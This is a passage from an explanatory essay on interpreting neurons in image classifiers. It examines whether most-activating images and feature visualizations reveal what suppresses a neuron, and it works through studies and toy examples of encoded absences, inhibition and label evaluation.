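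The figure of 82 per cent therefore overstates what people learn from most activating images alone. Publications often show a single synthesised image per neuron, and the 65 per cent in the last row is closer to that situation. Even this figure comes from an easy version of the task, since the two photographs were always from opposite ends of the range. Lay participants did about as well as experts, and channels that researchers had picked for being interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones.

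Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested more directly whether people can tell which part of an image causes the activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square to minimise the channel's activation in one copy and to maximise it in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the channel responds to dog heads, for example, they should choose the copy in which the head is still visible.

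The study recruited 323 crowdworkers, and the main experiment assigned 50 to each of five conditions. One group saw no reference images. The other four saw nine synthesised images, nine photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. All the references activated the channel strongly. Participants were right 60 per cent of the time without references and between 66 and 68 per cent of the time with references of any kind. A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored 63 per cent. The two lead researchers also took the test and did at most a few percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

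Because the references were all highly activating, this experiment is a fairer test of the usual way of reading visualizations. It gives little support to the idea that people can see in the image what causes the activation, at least beyond what they would guess from the photograph itself. It hardly tests the presence assumption, because the photographs were among those that activate the channel most and so probably contained little that suppresses it. The references showed only what excites the channel, so they would have been little help where covering a patch raised the activation. As Zimmermann and colleagues point out more generally, describing a mathematical function completely usually takes more than knowing its extremes.

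### How much of a neuron's effect the top images account for

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the highest activations matter to the network. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss (the measure of error used in training) on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the channel and added up the changes, starting with the most activating photograph.

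| Photographs, starting with the most activating | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% |

If every photograph mattered equally, the top 100 would account for 0.2 per cent of the effect. They account for over seven times that share, but there are too few of them to explain much of what the channel does. Some automatic labelling methods nevertheless use only the top 15 or the top 100.

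The lower activations can also have a different meaning. Neuron 136, in the same block as the bird neuron, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its lower activations come mainly from dog-like animals. Labels based on the top images miss the animals. To capture both, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, where each concept's value is the probability that it appears in the image. They fit the weights to all the activations and test the description by predicting activations on new photographs. For ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three earlier methods that focus on the highest activations. For a single neuron, a correlation of 0.38 means the description accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in activation.

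These results are strong evidence against the premise about the range, but they cannot properly test the presence assumption. For networks with ReLUs, Oikarinen and Weng use activations after the ReLU, and Hesse and colleagues object that this hides any suppression below zero. Measuring a channel's effect by setting it to zero has the same limitation. If an image already makes a channel zero everywhere, setting the channel to zero changes nothing, so the image counts as unimportant. The method could still detect milder suppression, such as that caused by a small dog beside the car.

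### Precision and recall of a label

A label can be wrong in two ways. The neuron may be active on images that do not show the concept, or inactive on images that do. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column is the number of images that both activate the neuron and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one.

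| Label | Activating images that show the concept | Images of the concept that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people the top images and ask whether it fits them. This measures only the first of the two proportions, on which "animal" scores as well as "pet". "Dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, score perfectly on the second proportion, so only the overlap identifies "pet" as the correct label.

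Researchers usually call the two proportions precision and recall, but they disagree about which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so recall is the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms.

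Suppression lowers the proportion of images showing a concept that activate the neuron, which the common check does not measure. The three made-up images with cars show a car alone, a car with a small dog and a car with a large dog. Only two of them activate the neuron, but "car" still passes the common check because every image that activates the neuron shows a car. The missed image suggests that something is wrong with the label, but it does not show whether the cause is the dog or something else, such as the car being too small or facing the wrong way.

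The other kind of error can be very common. Dalal and colleagues studied a ResNet trained to recognise scenes and found that one neuron labelled "skyscraper" was active on 99 per cent of skyscraper images, but also on 55 per cent of images without skyscrapers. If one image in a hundred showed a skyscraper, the neuron would be active on about 99 images with skyscrapers and more than 5,400 without, out of every 10,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the images that activated it would match its label.

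Combining neurons helped, as did ignoring weak activations. Three neurons labelled "skyscraper" were active together on 95 per cent of skyscraper images and on only 29 per cent of the others. A neuron for central reservations, the strips that divide the two sides of a road, was active on 85 per cent of images without one. Its activation exceeded 40 per cent of its maximum on 20 per cent of those images, and 60 per cent of its maximum on only 3 per cent.

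### Evaluations since 2025

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also compared 18 ways of scoring labels. They corrupted the concept data, for instance by deleting half of a concept's labels at random, and checked whether each score fell. Only five passed their tests, including the overlap in the table above and the correlation between the concept and the activation. Checking only highly activating inputs failed, as did comparing the average activation with and without the concept.

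Computing the correlation requires someone to judge whether the concept appears in each image of the dataset, which would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut the cost of their whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and accounting statistically for raters' mistakes. On two vision networks, the weighted sums of concepts gave the best labels overall, ahead of newer methods in which a language model writes the description.

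Other recent evaluations also go beyond asking whether a label fits the top images:

- *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) scores a label separately for a chosen range of activations. One measure is the share of the concept's image regions that the neuron picks out within that range, and another is the share of the neuron's activations that fall inside those regions.
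- *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses an image generator to make pictures of the labelled concept and measures the neuron's average activation on them. Because a neuron may fire strongly for many things, it also measures how well the activation separates these pictures from unrelated ones.
- *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a task like that of Borowski and colleagues to a language model. GPT-5.4 looks at a neuron's top 20 images, with maps of where the neuron was active, and has to find the five activating images among ten new ones. It sees no low-activation references.

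These tests are much stricter than naming what nine pictures have in common. They measure how closely a neuron's activation follows a concept, or how well its top images predict its response to others. A "car" neuron that follows cars imperfectly will score lower, but finding out that dogs are lowering its activation requires adding a dog to the picture or looking for images that lower the activation.

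### The case for the presence assumption

The presence assumption has served well as a working rule. Researchers who relied on it have found many labels that survive further testing, such as those for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The figures for central reservations also suggest that the rule works best near a neuron's maximum activation, which is where feature visualization applies it. Weak activations of that neuron are poor evidence that the labelled concept is present, but activations near its maximum are rare without the concept. Every label is a simplification, and one that leaves out every suppressor can still be a useful summary of what excites the neuron.

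Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) study inhibition, but in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* they also forcefully present an argument based on the ReLU. They ask what use it is to know that an image produces a large negative value if the ReLU discards that information. Later layers receive the same zero from the car neuron whether the image shows an empty sky or a large dog. On this view, a neuron can only signal that something is present, and researchers are right to look for what that is.

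The argument justifies ignoring differences between inputs that all leave the neuron silent, but not ignoring suppression, which also changes the neuron's output. A small dog lowers the car neuron's activation without silencing it, and the next layer receives the lower value. The argument does not apply to logits, since they have no ReLU after them.

Hamblin and colleagues add that a feature is useful to a network only if it responds to some things and not to others. A neuron that fires for duck bills as well as bananas is a poor banana detector. If negative weights from duck-detecting neurons stop it from firing for duck bills, the label "banana" is correct partly because of inhibition that the most activating image does not show.

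How misleading the presence assumption is therefore depends on the suppressor. If the suppressor only resembles the concept, as a duck bill resembles a banana, the label already excludes it but doesn't explain how the network distinguishes the two. If the suppressor can appear alongside the concept, as a dog can beside a car, the label leads to false predictions. Hesse and colleagues' definition of an encoded absence covers both cases, because it requires only that adding the suppressor to an input lowers the neuron's activation.

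## What it means for a neuron to encode an absence

Hesse and colleagues write an input as [x, C], where C is 1 if a certain concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and x is the rest of the input, which they call the context. A neuron with activation f encodes the absence of the concept in the context x if

f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0])

In words, adding the concept while keeping everything else the same lowers the neuron's activation.

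Adding a small dog to the picture of a car lowers the made-up car neuron's activation from 3.5 to 1.5, so in that context the neuron encodes the absence of the dog. Adding the same dog to the empty sky lowers the pre-activation from −0.5 to −2.5 but leaves the activation at zero, so whether the neuron encodes the dog's absence there depends on whether f is the value before or after the ReLU. Hesse and colleagues state the definition for "the activation" but use the pre-activation when they search for suppressing concepts. If f is the pre-activation, the neuron encodes the dog's absence in both pictures.

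### The intervention behind the definition

The definition compares two versions of one input. In the notation of causal inference, do(C = 1) means setting C to 1 by intervention, rather than selecting inputs where C is already 1. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, show why this distinction matters with a bicycle classifier. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in training photographs, but the classifier does not use the cars. Photographs with cars will still get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles, but editing out the cars would leave the scores almost unchanged.

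Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on artificial images of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and changing only a bar's colour did not change its prediction. But TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

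A correlation can make a concept appear to suppress a neuron when it doesn't. If dogs and cars seldom appear together, a car neuron with no connection to any dog detector will be less active on photographs of dogs than on others. Only adding a dog to a picture of a car would show that dogs have no effect on the neuron.

Goyal and colleagues measure a concept's average effect over many images:

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

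Hesse and colleagues' definition applies to one context at a time, so a neuron can encode a concept's absence in some contexts even if adding the concept doesn't change its activation on average. Suppose adding a dog raises a neuron's activation by 1 on grass and lowers it by 2 on snow. If two thirds of the images show grass and the rest show snow, the average effect is zero, but the neuron still encodes the absence of dogs in every snow image.

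### Adding a concept to a photograph

A program that draws bars can change their colour without changing anything else, but adding or removing an object in a photograph also changes what is visible behind it. Removing a dog leaves a hole, and whatever fills the hole may also affect the neuron. If an added dog covers a car's wheels, the car neuron's activation may fall even if the neuron has no negative weights. Any opaque object could have this effect, so an experiment that pastes suppressors into photographs needs a comparison with irrelevant patches of the same size.

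Some concepts are difficult to change. To measure how the concept "male" affects a classifier for doctors, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. They used an image generator to approximate such changes, producing pairs of images meant to differ only in the chosen concept. But a generator trained on photographs can learn their correlations, and may add cars whenever it adds bicycles. The notation also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, such as day and night.

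Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition describes an idealised intervention and that their experiments only approximate it. As a check, they took one image from each of three experiments in which they controlled how the images were made, and inserted the suspected suppressor, such as a coloured patch beside a skin lesion. Attribution then gave the inserted part a strongly negative score, whereas the original image had shown little or no inhibition. This supports their interpretation of those experiments, but a suspected suppressor cannot be inserted as cleanly into photographs of dogs and cars.

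### Silence and the logical NOT

A neuron may be inactive on a picture of a mushroom because it encodes the absence of mushrooms, or because mushrooms have no effect on it. To find out which, one has to add the mushroom to a picture that activates the neuron. For example, if a car neuron's activation stays at 3.5 after the mushroom is added, mushrooms do not suppress it.

The logical NOT in some neuron labels is easier to mistake for an encoded absence. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe neurons with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied a network that recognises scenes, using images whose pixels people had labelled with concepts. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5 per cent of positions with the highest activations, then searched for the formula whose pixels best overlapped with those positions, using the same measure of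 overlap as in the pet neuron example. The search built formulas of up to ten concepts and kept the ten best candidates at each step.

The average overlap rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", but its formula covered sports fields other than football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Ten of these had formulas of the form "A AND NOT B", which they call specialisation.

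A formula of the form "A AND NOT B" can fit a neuron perfectly even if B does not suppress the neuron. Suppose a dataset has 100 positions with water, 60 muddy and 40 blue, and a neuron is active only at the 60 muddy ones. "Water" overlaps with the neuron's activity at 60/100, or 0.6, while "water AND NOT blue" overlaps at 60/60, or 1. But the neuron may simply respond to brown. If so, painting a boat on the muddy river blue would not lower the neuron's activation in the surrounding water.

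The method can also miss a real suppressor. If each pixel has only one object label, no pixel belongs to both "car" and "dog", so "car AND NOT dog" covers exactly the same pixels as "car". The two formulas have the same overlap however strongly dogs suppress the neuron. It is therefore unsurprising that Hesse and colleagues found no more suppression from pasting the negated concepts into images than from pasting random patches.

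Later work has improved the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds formulas for several ranges of activation, not just the highest. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the risk that a search that keeps only a few candidates will miss the best formula. Even a formula with the best possible overlap is still evidence only about where the neuron is active.

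Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Some of its neurons tend to be active when the word "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. This pattern suggests a test: adding "man" to the second sentence would show whether the word lowers the activation. Inserting a word into a sentence is also much easier than inserting a dog into an image.

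### Pertinent negatives and black pixels

Doctors often base a diagnosis partly on symptoms a patient does not have. A cough, a cold and a fever could mean flu or pneumonia, but without sputum or chills, flu is more likely. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call these missing symptoms pertinent negatives and look for their equivalent in classifiers. For a handwritten 3, one pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5. Their method searches for a small set of background pixels that would change the predicted class if brightened. A penalty keeps the altered image similar to real digits.

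Pertinent negatives explain why a model chooses one class over another, whereas an encoded absence concerns the activation of one neuron. Suppose the drawing gives a logit of 6 for "3" and 4 for "5", and the added line raises the "5" logit to 7 without affecting the "3" logit. The line is a pertinent negative because adding it changes the predicted class. But the "3" logit does not encode the line's absence, because adding the line does not lower it. If another line lowered the "3" logit from 6 to 5 and left the "5" logit at 4, the "3" logit would encode that line's absence, although the prediction would still be "3".

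Adding something to these digits is simple because they are white on black, so a black pixel means no ink. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that in colour images, the most common pixel value could play the same role. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, point out that brightening an object that is darker than its background can make it disappear, which a method that defines addition by pixel values would count as adding something. Black pixels can also be part of what the network detects, such as the coat of a black dog. Hesse and colleagues therefore object that, in photographs, it would be unclear whether a network relied on the presence of black pixels or on the absence of something else.

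Luss and colleagues instead define addition using attributes that people can name, such as glasses or a smile in a picture of a face. A separate function measures how strongly each attribute appears. Adding means increasing some attributes without reducing any others, while an image generator keeps the picture realistic. This is much closer to adding a concept in Hesse and colleagues' sense, but it can only find suppressors among attributes that someone has chosen or a model has learned.

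### Opposites and counterfactuals

Some activation functions keep negative values. Tanh, for example, converts any number into one between −1 and 1 with the same sign. Suppose a tanh neuron has a pre-activation of 1 for a bright patch, −1 for a dark patch and 0 for a medium grey patch. Its outputs are about 0.76, −0.76 and 0. Darkness lowers the activation, so the neuron encodes the absence of darkness. But it also signals darkness, because later neurons receive −0.76 for the dark patch and 0 for the grey one. A ReLU would output 0 for both.

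A network could use a tanh neuron's negative values for the presence of a concept and its positive values for the concept's absence. Hesse and colleagues note that the most and least activating images would then need the opposite interpretation. But a concept that suppresses a neuron need not be the opposite of the one the neuron encodes, as when dogs suppress the car neuron.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would change the network's decision. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation. Counterfactual explanations, too, can leave it unclear whether a network relies on something's presence or its absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish images with a green pixel (class 1) from images without one (class 2). They then applied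 a counterfactual method that swaps patches between two images. It correctly identified the green pixel as the important difference, but two very different networks could have produced the same result:

| Made-up network and image | Class 1 logit | Class 2 logit |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, with green pixel | 4 | 2 |
| Network A, without green pixel | 0 | 2 |
| Network B, with green pixel | 2 | 0 |
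| Network B, without green pixel | 2 | 4 |

Removing the green pixel changes the decision from class 1 to class 2 in both networks. In network A, this happens because the class 1 logit encodes the pixel's presence, and in network B, because the class 2 logit encodes its absence. Looking at each logit separately distinguishes the two cases here, but it might not in a photograph, where swapping one dog's snout for another's removes one concept and adds another at the same time.

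### How little the definition requires

Any decrease in activation satisfies the definition, even from 3.5 to 3.49, and it only has to happen in one context. The concept also doesn't have to be one that people can name. So if a neuron has a negative weight on an earlier neuron, it may encode the absence of whatever excites the earlier neuron.

Not every candidate concept qualifies as an encoded absence, because it may also act through other weights. If a dog equally excites a fur neuron with a weight of −2 and a paw neuron with a weight of 3, adding the dog raises the activation overall. But according to *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract, half of the weights in a typical network are negative, so it would be surprising if many neurons encoded no absence at all. The claim that a neuron encodes an absence is therefore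 informative only if it specifies the concept, the contexts, and how far the activation falls.

For directions in activation space, the definition is weaker still. Hesse and colleagues replace the neuron's activation with a_v, the activation along a direction v, so that v encodes the absence of a concept if

a_v([x, C = 1]) < a_v([x, C = 0])

Suppose adding a dog changes the pre-activations of two neurons from (2, 1) to (5, 5). The activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) rises from 2 to 7. Along the opposite direction, (−0.6, −0.8), it falls from −2 to −7, so that direction encodes the dog's absence. Any concept that changes a layer's pre-activations has such a direction. Extending the idea of encoding an absence from neurons to directions is therefore useful only for directions that matter for some other reason, such as being the direction of a later neuron's weights.

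The extension to directions also covers polysemantic neurons. Hesse and colleagues argue that such a neuron can encode several presences and several absences, so its description is longer but still correct. Polysemanticity also makes the choice of context more important. Suppose a neuron responds to cars and cats through separate earlier neurons, and trees inhibit only the one for cars. Adding a tree would lower the activation on a picture of a car but not on one of a cat, so a researcher who tried only cats would miss the suppression.

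### Signalling an absence or sharpening a presence detector

Even a large and consistent decrease in activation does not show what the neuron signals. In their summary for general readers, Hesse and colleagues write that understanding a network also requires looking at what it "implicitly rules out". Hamblin and colleagues, by contrast, see negative weights as keeping a presence detector accurate, as with the banana detector that should not fire for duck bills.

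Two made-up neurons illustrate the difference. The first has a weight of 2 on yellow curves and −2 on ducks' eyes, with no bias. The second has a weight of −2 on colour and a bias of 3. The last column gives the activation after deleting the negative weight.

| Neuron | Image | Activation | Without the negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana (curve 2, eye 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Banana | Duck's head (curve 1.5, eye 2) | 0 | 3 |
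| Banana | Blank (curve 0, eye 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Black-and-white | Black-and-white photograph (colour 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Black-and-white | Colour photograph (colour 2) | 0 | 3 |
| Black-and-white | Blank (colour 0) | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons satisfy the definition, because adding a duck's eye to the picture of the banana lowers the first neuron's activation, and adding colour lowers the second's. Without its negative weight, the first neuron still responds to bananas but also responds to ducks, so it is a presence detector that the negative weight makes more accurate. Removing the second neuron's negative weight makes its output the same for every image, so its activation signals only the absence of colour. InceptionV1 may have a real neuron of this second kind. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the model's black-and-white detector consists mostly of negative weights that inhibit colourful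 features.

The car neuron is an intermediate case. It detects the combination of a car and no dog. It does not respond to the empty sky, so it is not a general detector of the absence of dogs. Its negative weight also does not correct a mistake, because fur would not excite the neuron even if the weight were zero.

To show that a real neuron signals an absence, a researcher would need evidence that its activation depends mainly on whether the suppressor is missing, at least among inputs that contain everything else the neuron needs to activate. Later layers would also have to use that information. A researcher could test whether they do by leaving the suppressor in the image but setting the neuron to the activation it would have if the suppressor were absent. If the network's output then moves towards what it would be without the suppressor, later layers are using the signal.

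If the neuron is instead a sharpened presence detector, deleting its negative weights should make it respond to the suppressor alone, as the banana neuron does to the duck. The position of the suppressor may also matter. If the inhibition only prevents local mistakes, a duck in one corner of a picture should not affect the channel's response to a banana in the opposite corner.

The same neuron can detect the presence of one concept and encode the absence of another. Hesse and colleagues' main example is the "Irish setter" logit, which falls when the snout of another breed appears. Other breeds share many features with setters and would probably raise the logit too much without this inhibition, so the inhibition makes the logit a more selective setter detector. But the absence of a spaniel's snout is also evidence for the class, because the logit directly affects the predicted probability,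 and a picture without the snout gets a higher probability of "Irish setter" than the same picture with it.

Another possibility is that the inhibition mainly compensates for having too few neurons. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, two for each number, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, the inputs had to share hidden neurons, and each input both excited and inhibited the outputs for other numbers. Where the inhibition was stronger than the excitation, the output's pre-activation encoded the absence of an irrelevant number.

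Negative weights can also be necessary to a computation, rather than a by-product of limited space. Hamblin and colleagues trained networks to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With enough hidden neurons, one neuron detects that at least one input is on and excites the output, while another detects that both are on and inhibits it. Without that inhibition, the output would be wrong when both inputs are on. Hamblin and colleagues could tell the two kinds of inhibition apart because they knew how each output depended on the inputs, which is what researchers studying a neuron in an image classifier are trying to find out.

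## How a network computes an absence, and why maximisation does not show it

To signal that a concept is missing, a neuron needs a negative weight on an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and something that keeps it active when that detector is inactive. Hesse and colleagues call the second requirement the positive potential. They use this construction to prove that networks can encode absences. The proof starts from a layer whose neurons encode only presences and adds one neuron that encodes an absence, so no earlier layer has to encode one already.

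The ReLU makes the positive potential necessary. A neuron with no bias and a single weight of −3 on a dog detector outputs zero with or without a dog. If something else adds 1 to its pre-activation, the output is 1 without the dog and 0 when the dog detector's output is 1.

### Sources of positive potential

Hesse and colleagues describe three sources of the positive potential. It can come from another concept, such as the wheels and windows that excite the made-up car neuron. It can also come from the average activation of the previous layer. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.25 on each of eight texture detectors. If their activations average 0.5 on a typical photograph, they add 8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1 to the neuron's input, whichever textures the photograph contains. Finally, the bias can keep the neuron active, since it adds the same amount for every image.

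A bias works even on a blank image, where the eight texture detectors would add nothing. Hesse and colleagues expect the other sources to be fairly stable too, because photographs contain a lot of detail and some features, such as backgrounds, are nearly always present. Tables in which most entries are zero could be more difficult. But a table may also record an absence explicitly, and then a network has less need to compute it.

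A network can encode an absence even without negative weights if it normalises a layer's activations, for example by dividing each one by their sum. Suppose three detectors respond to cars, trees and dogs, and a later neuron adds the normalised values for cars and trees. With activations of 2, 2 and 0, the result is 4/4 = 1. If a dog raises the third activation to 4, the result falls to 4/8 = 0.5. Hamblin and colleagues point out that the softmax at the end of a classifier has a similar effect.

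### Two neurons with the same most activating input

Let a and b measure how strongly an image shows two concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Three neurons have these pre-activations:

neuron 1 = 2a − 3b + 0.5

neuron 2 = 2a + 0.5

neuron 3 = 1 − 3b

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept (a = 0, b = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only a (a = 1, b = 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
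| Only b (a = 0, b = 1) | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Both (a = 1, b = 1) | −0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

Neurons 1 and 2 both reach their highest value, 2.5, on an image that shows only a. When the image also shows b, neuron 2 stays at 2.5 but neuron 1 falls to −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

Suppose the search for each neuron starts from an image with a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, and the regulariser subtracts 0.5 × (a + b). For both neurons, the search raises a, because each unit of a adds 2 to the activation and only 0.5 to the penalty. It also lowers b, which reduces the penalty for both neurons but raises the activation only for neuron 1. Both searches end at a = 1 and b = 0. If a stands for cars and b for dogs, both searches produce a picture of a car.

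Without the regulariser, the search for neuron 2, which ignores dogs, would leave b at 0.3, so its picture would contain a faint dog. The picture for the neuron that dogs suppress would contain no dog.

The search may compute the missing information along the way. For neuron 1, the gradient includes a slope of −3 for b, compared with 0 for neuron 2. But people normally look at the final image, not at the gradients that led to it. And if b is the output of a dog detector that the starting noise leaves inactive, the search can produce a car without the detector ever affecting the gradient.

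Rewarding differences between several images might help a little, because dogs could then appear in some of neuron 2's images while barely lowering its activation, whereas they would still lower neuron 1's. But neuron 1's images would also lack many other things, so a researcher would find the absence of dogs informative only if they already suspected that dogs mattered.

### When any image without the concept will do

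Neuron 3 has no preferred concept. Its highest value is 1, and every image without b reaches it, whether the image shows a car or an empty sky. From the same starting point, a search without a regulariser lowers b to zero and leaves a at 0.4, because a has no effect on the neuron. This produces the starting noise minus whatever resembled b. With the regulariser, a also falls to zero and the image is blank. A learned image generator would produce some realistic picture without b. In each case, the picture depends on the starting point and the regulariser, although the neuron follows a simple rule.

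Trained neurons seldom have exact ties like this, but near-ties may be more misleading. Suppose neuron 3 also has a tiny positive weight on grass, making its pre-activation 1 − 3b + 0.01c, where c measures grass from 0 to 1. Photographs with a lot of grass and no b will activate it most, and a search with a weak enough penalty will fill the image with grass. A researcher might well label it a grass neuron, although b can change its pre-activation 300 times as much as grass can.

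### Why negative pixels make a difference

A linear filter that takes pixels as its input avoids the problem, provided that pixel values can be negative. Let a and b now be the brightness of two areas of an image relative to a medium grey, from −1 for black to 1 for white. The regulariser now penalises any departure from grey, in either direction. The same three formulas then have different solutions:

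| Neuron | Area a | Area b | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − 3b + 0.5 | White | Black | 5.5 |
| 2a + 0.5 | White | Grey | 2.5 |
| 1 − 3b | Grey | Black | 4 |

Each negative weight now appears as a dark area, so the three neurons have three different most activating images. This is the linear solution again, in which the most activating input points in the same direction as the weights. The least activating input points in the opposite direction, so it is the photographic negative of the most activating one and contains no new information about the weights.

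Hamblin and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the first layer of InceptionV1. The photographs that inhibited a neuron most looked like colour-reversed versions of those that excited it most. For example, one neuron was excited by orange above black and inhibited by black above orange. In late layers, the two sets of photographs seemed to have no visual relationship, probably because a pixel can be darker than grey, but the amount of dog in an image cannot fall below zero. Once the dog detector's output is zero, the search cannot lower it further, and nothing in the picture corresponds to the negative weight.

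Some absences are visible in deeper layers too. Like neuron 3, InceptionV1's black-and-white detector has mostly negative weights, so its bias or its smaller weights must keep it active on grey images. Its most activating image is still informative because people expect colour in a picture and notice when it is missing, but they wouldn't notice a missing dog that they had no reason to expect.

### A hand-built motion detector

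Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network whose weights they set by hand. They based it on a model of insect vision by Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt, who published a study of motion perception in the weevil *Chlorophanus* in 1956. The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector has two mirror-image subunits. Each compares the light at neighbouring points at slightly different times, so one responds to rightward motion and the other to leftward motion. An output neuron subtracts one response from the other.

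In the fruit fly *Drosophila*, motion to the right excites certain neurons in the lobula plate, a part of the fly's visual system, and motion to the left inhibits them. An approaching predator grows in the fly's view, so its edges move in several directions at once. The inhibition from leftward motion lets the fly distinguish the predator from something moving to the right.

The artificial version takes two consecutive video frames as input and has two convolutional layers, each with two channels and no biases. The first layer compares pairs of neighbouring pixels across the two frames. After a ReLU, one of its channels responds to motion to the right and the other to motion to the left. The second layer combines these channels at each position, and the network averages the results over the whole image. One output has weights of 1 and −1, so it subtracts leftward from rightward motion. The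 other has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and responds to motion in both directions. If each direction of motion gives its channel a value of 1, the second layer computes:

| Motion | One-way output (1, −1) | Two-way output (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| To the right | 1 | 0.5 |
| To the left | −1 | 0.5 |
| In both directions | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Hesse and colleagues generated one sequence with rightward motion and one with motion in both directions, and the outputs reliably distinguished the two. They then searched the sequences for the patches that activated each output most and least, rather than synthesising inputs.

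For the two-way output, the most activating patch gave a correct explanation. The least activating patch had an activation of zero, so nothing in the data suppressed this output. For the one-way output, the most activating patch showed only motion to the right. The patch would be the same if the weight on leftward motion were 0 instead of −1, just as neurons 1 and 2 have the same most activating input. A complete explanation also needs the least activating patch, which showed the leftward motion that suppresses this output.

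Attribution had a similar limitation. Hesse and colleagues scored the parts of the rightward sequence for their effect on the one-way output, and the scores highlighted only rightward motion because the sequence contained no other motion. In the sequence with both directions, leftward motion had negative scores.

Hesse and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation would include. The experiment is therefore a clean test of the explanation methods, but it cannot show that training would produce such a neuron.

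### A trained green-pixel classifier

Hesse and colleagues next trained a network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. They generated 20,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels and 1,000 test images. Every image contained 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or a mixture of the two, and half of the training images also contained one green pixel.

The classifier has two convolutional layers whose windows cover a single pixel. The first layer turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into two channels, followed by a ReLU, and the second turns these into two outputs. The network then averages each output over all 1,024 positions. It has ten weights and no biases. Training sometimes failed, probably because the network is so simple, so Hesse and colleagues reported the best of five runs.

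In that run, one channel responded to green and the other to red and blue. The output unit for images without green had a positive weight on the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight on the green one. This is the construction from the proof, with red and blue pixels as the positive potential. Because every image contains them, they work almost like a bias.

This output had an average activation of 0.22 on images without a green pixel, and adding one lowered the average to −0.11. An image has about ten other coloured pixels on average, so each of them adds about 0.022. The green pixel subtracts 0.33, which is 15 times as much, so it can outweigh all the others in a typical image.

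| Output | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|
| Green pixel present | Green | Other colours |
| Green pixel absent | Other colours | Green |

The patch that most activates the output for images without green makes that output look like a detector for red and blue pixels. This is misleading, because red and blue pixels are equally common in both classes and so cannot distinguish them. The green pixel, whose presence or absence determines the class, appears only in the least activating patch.

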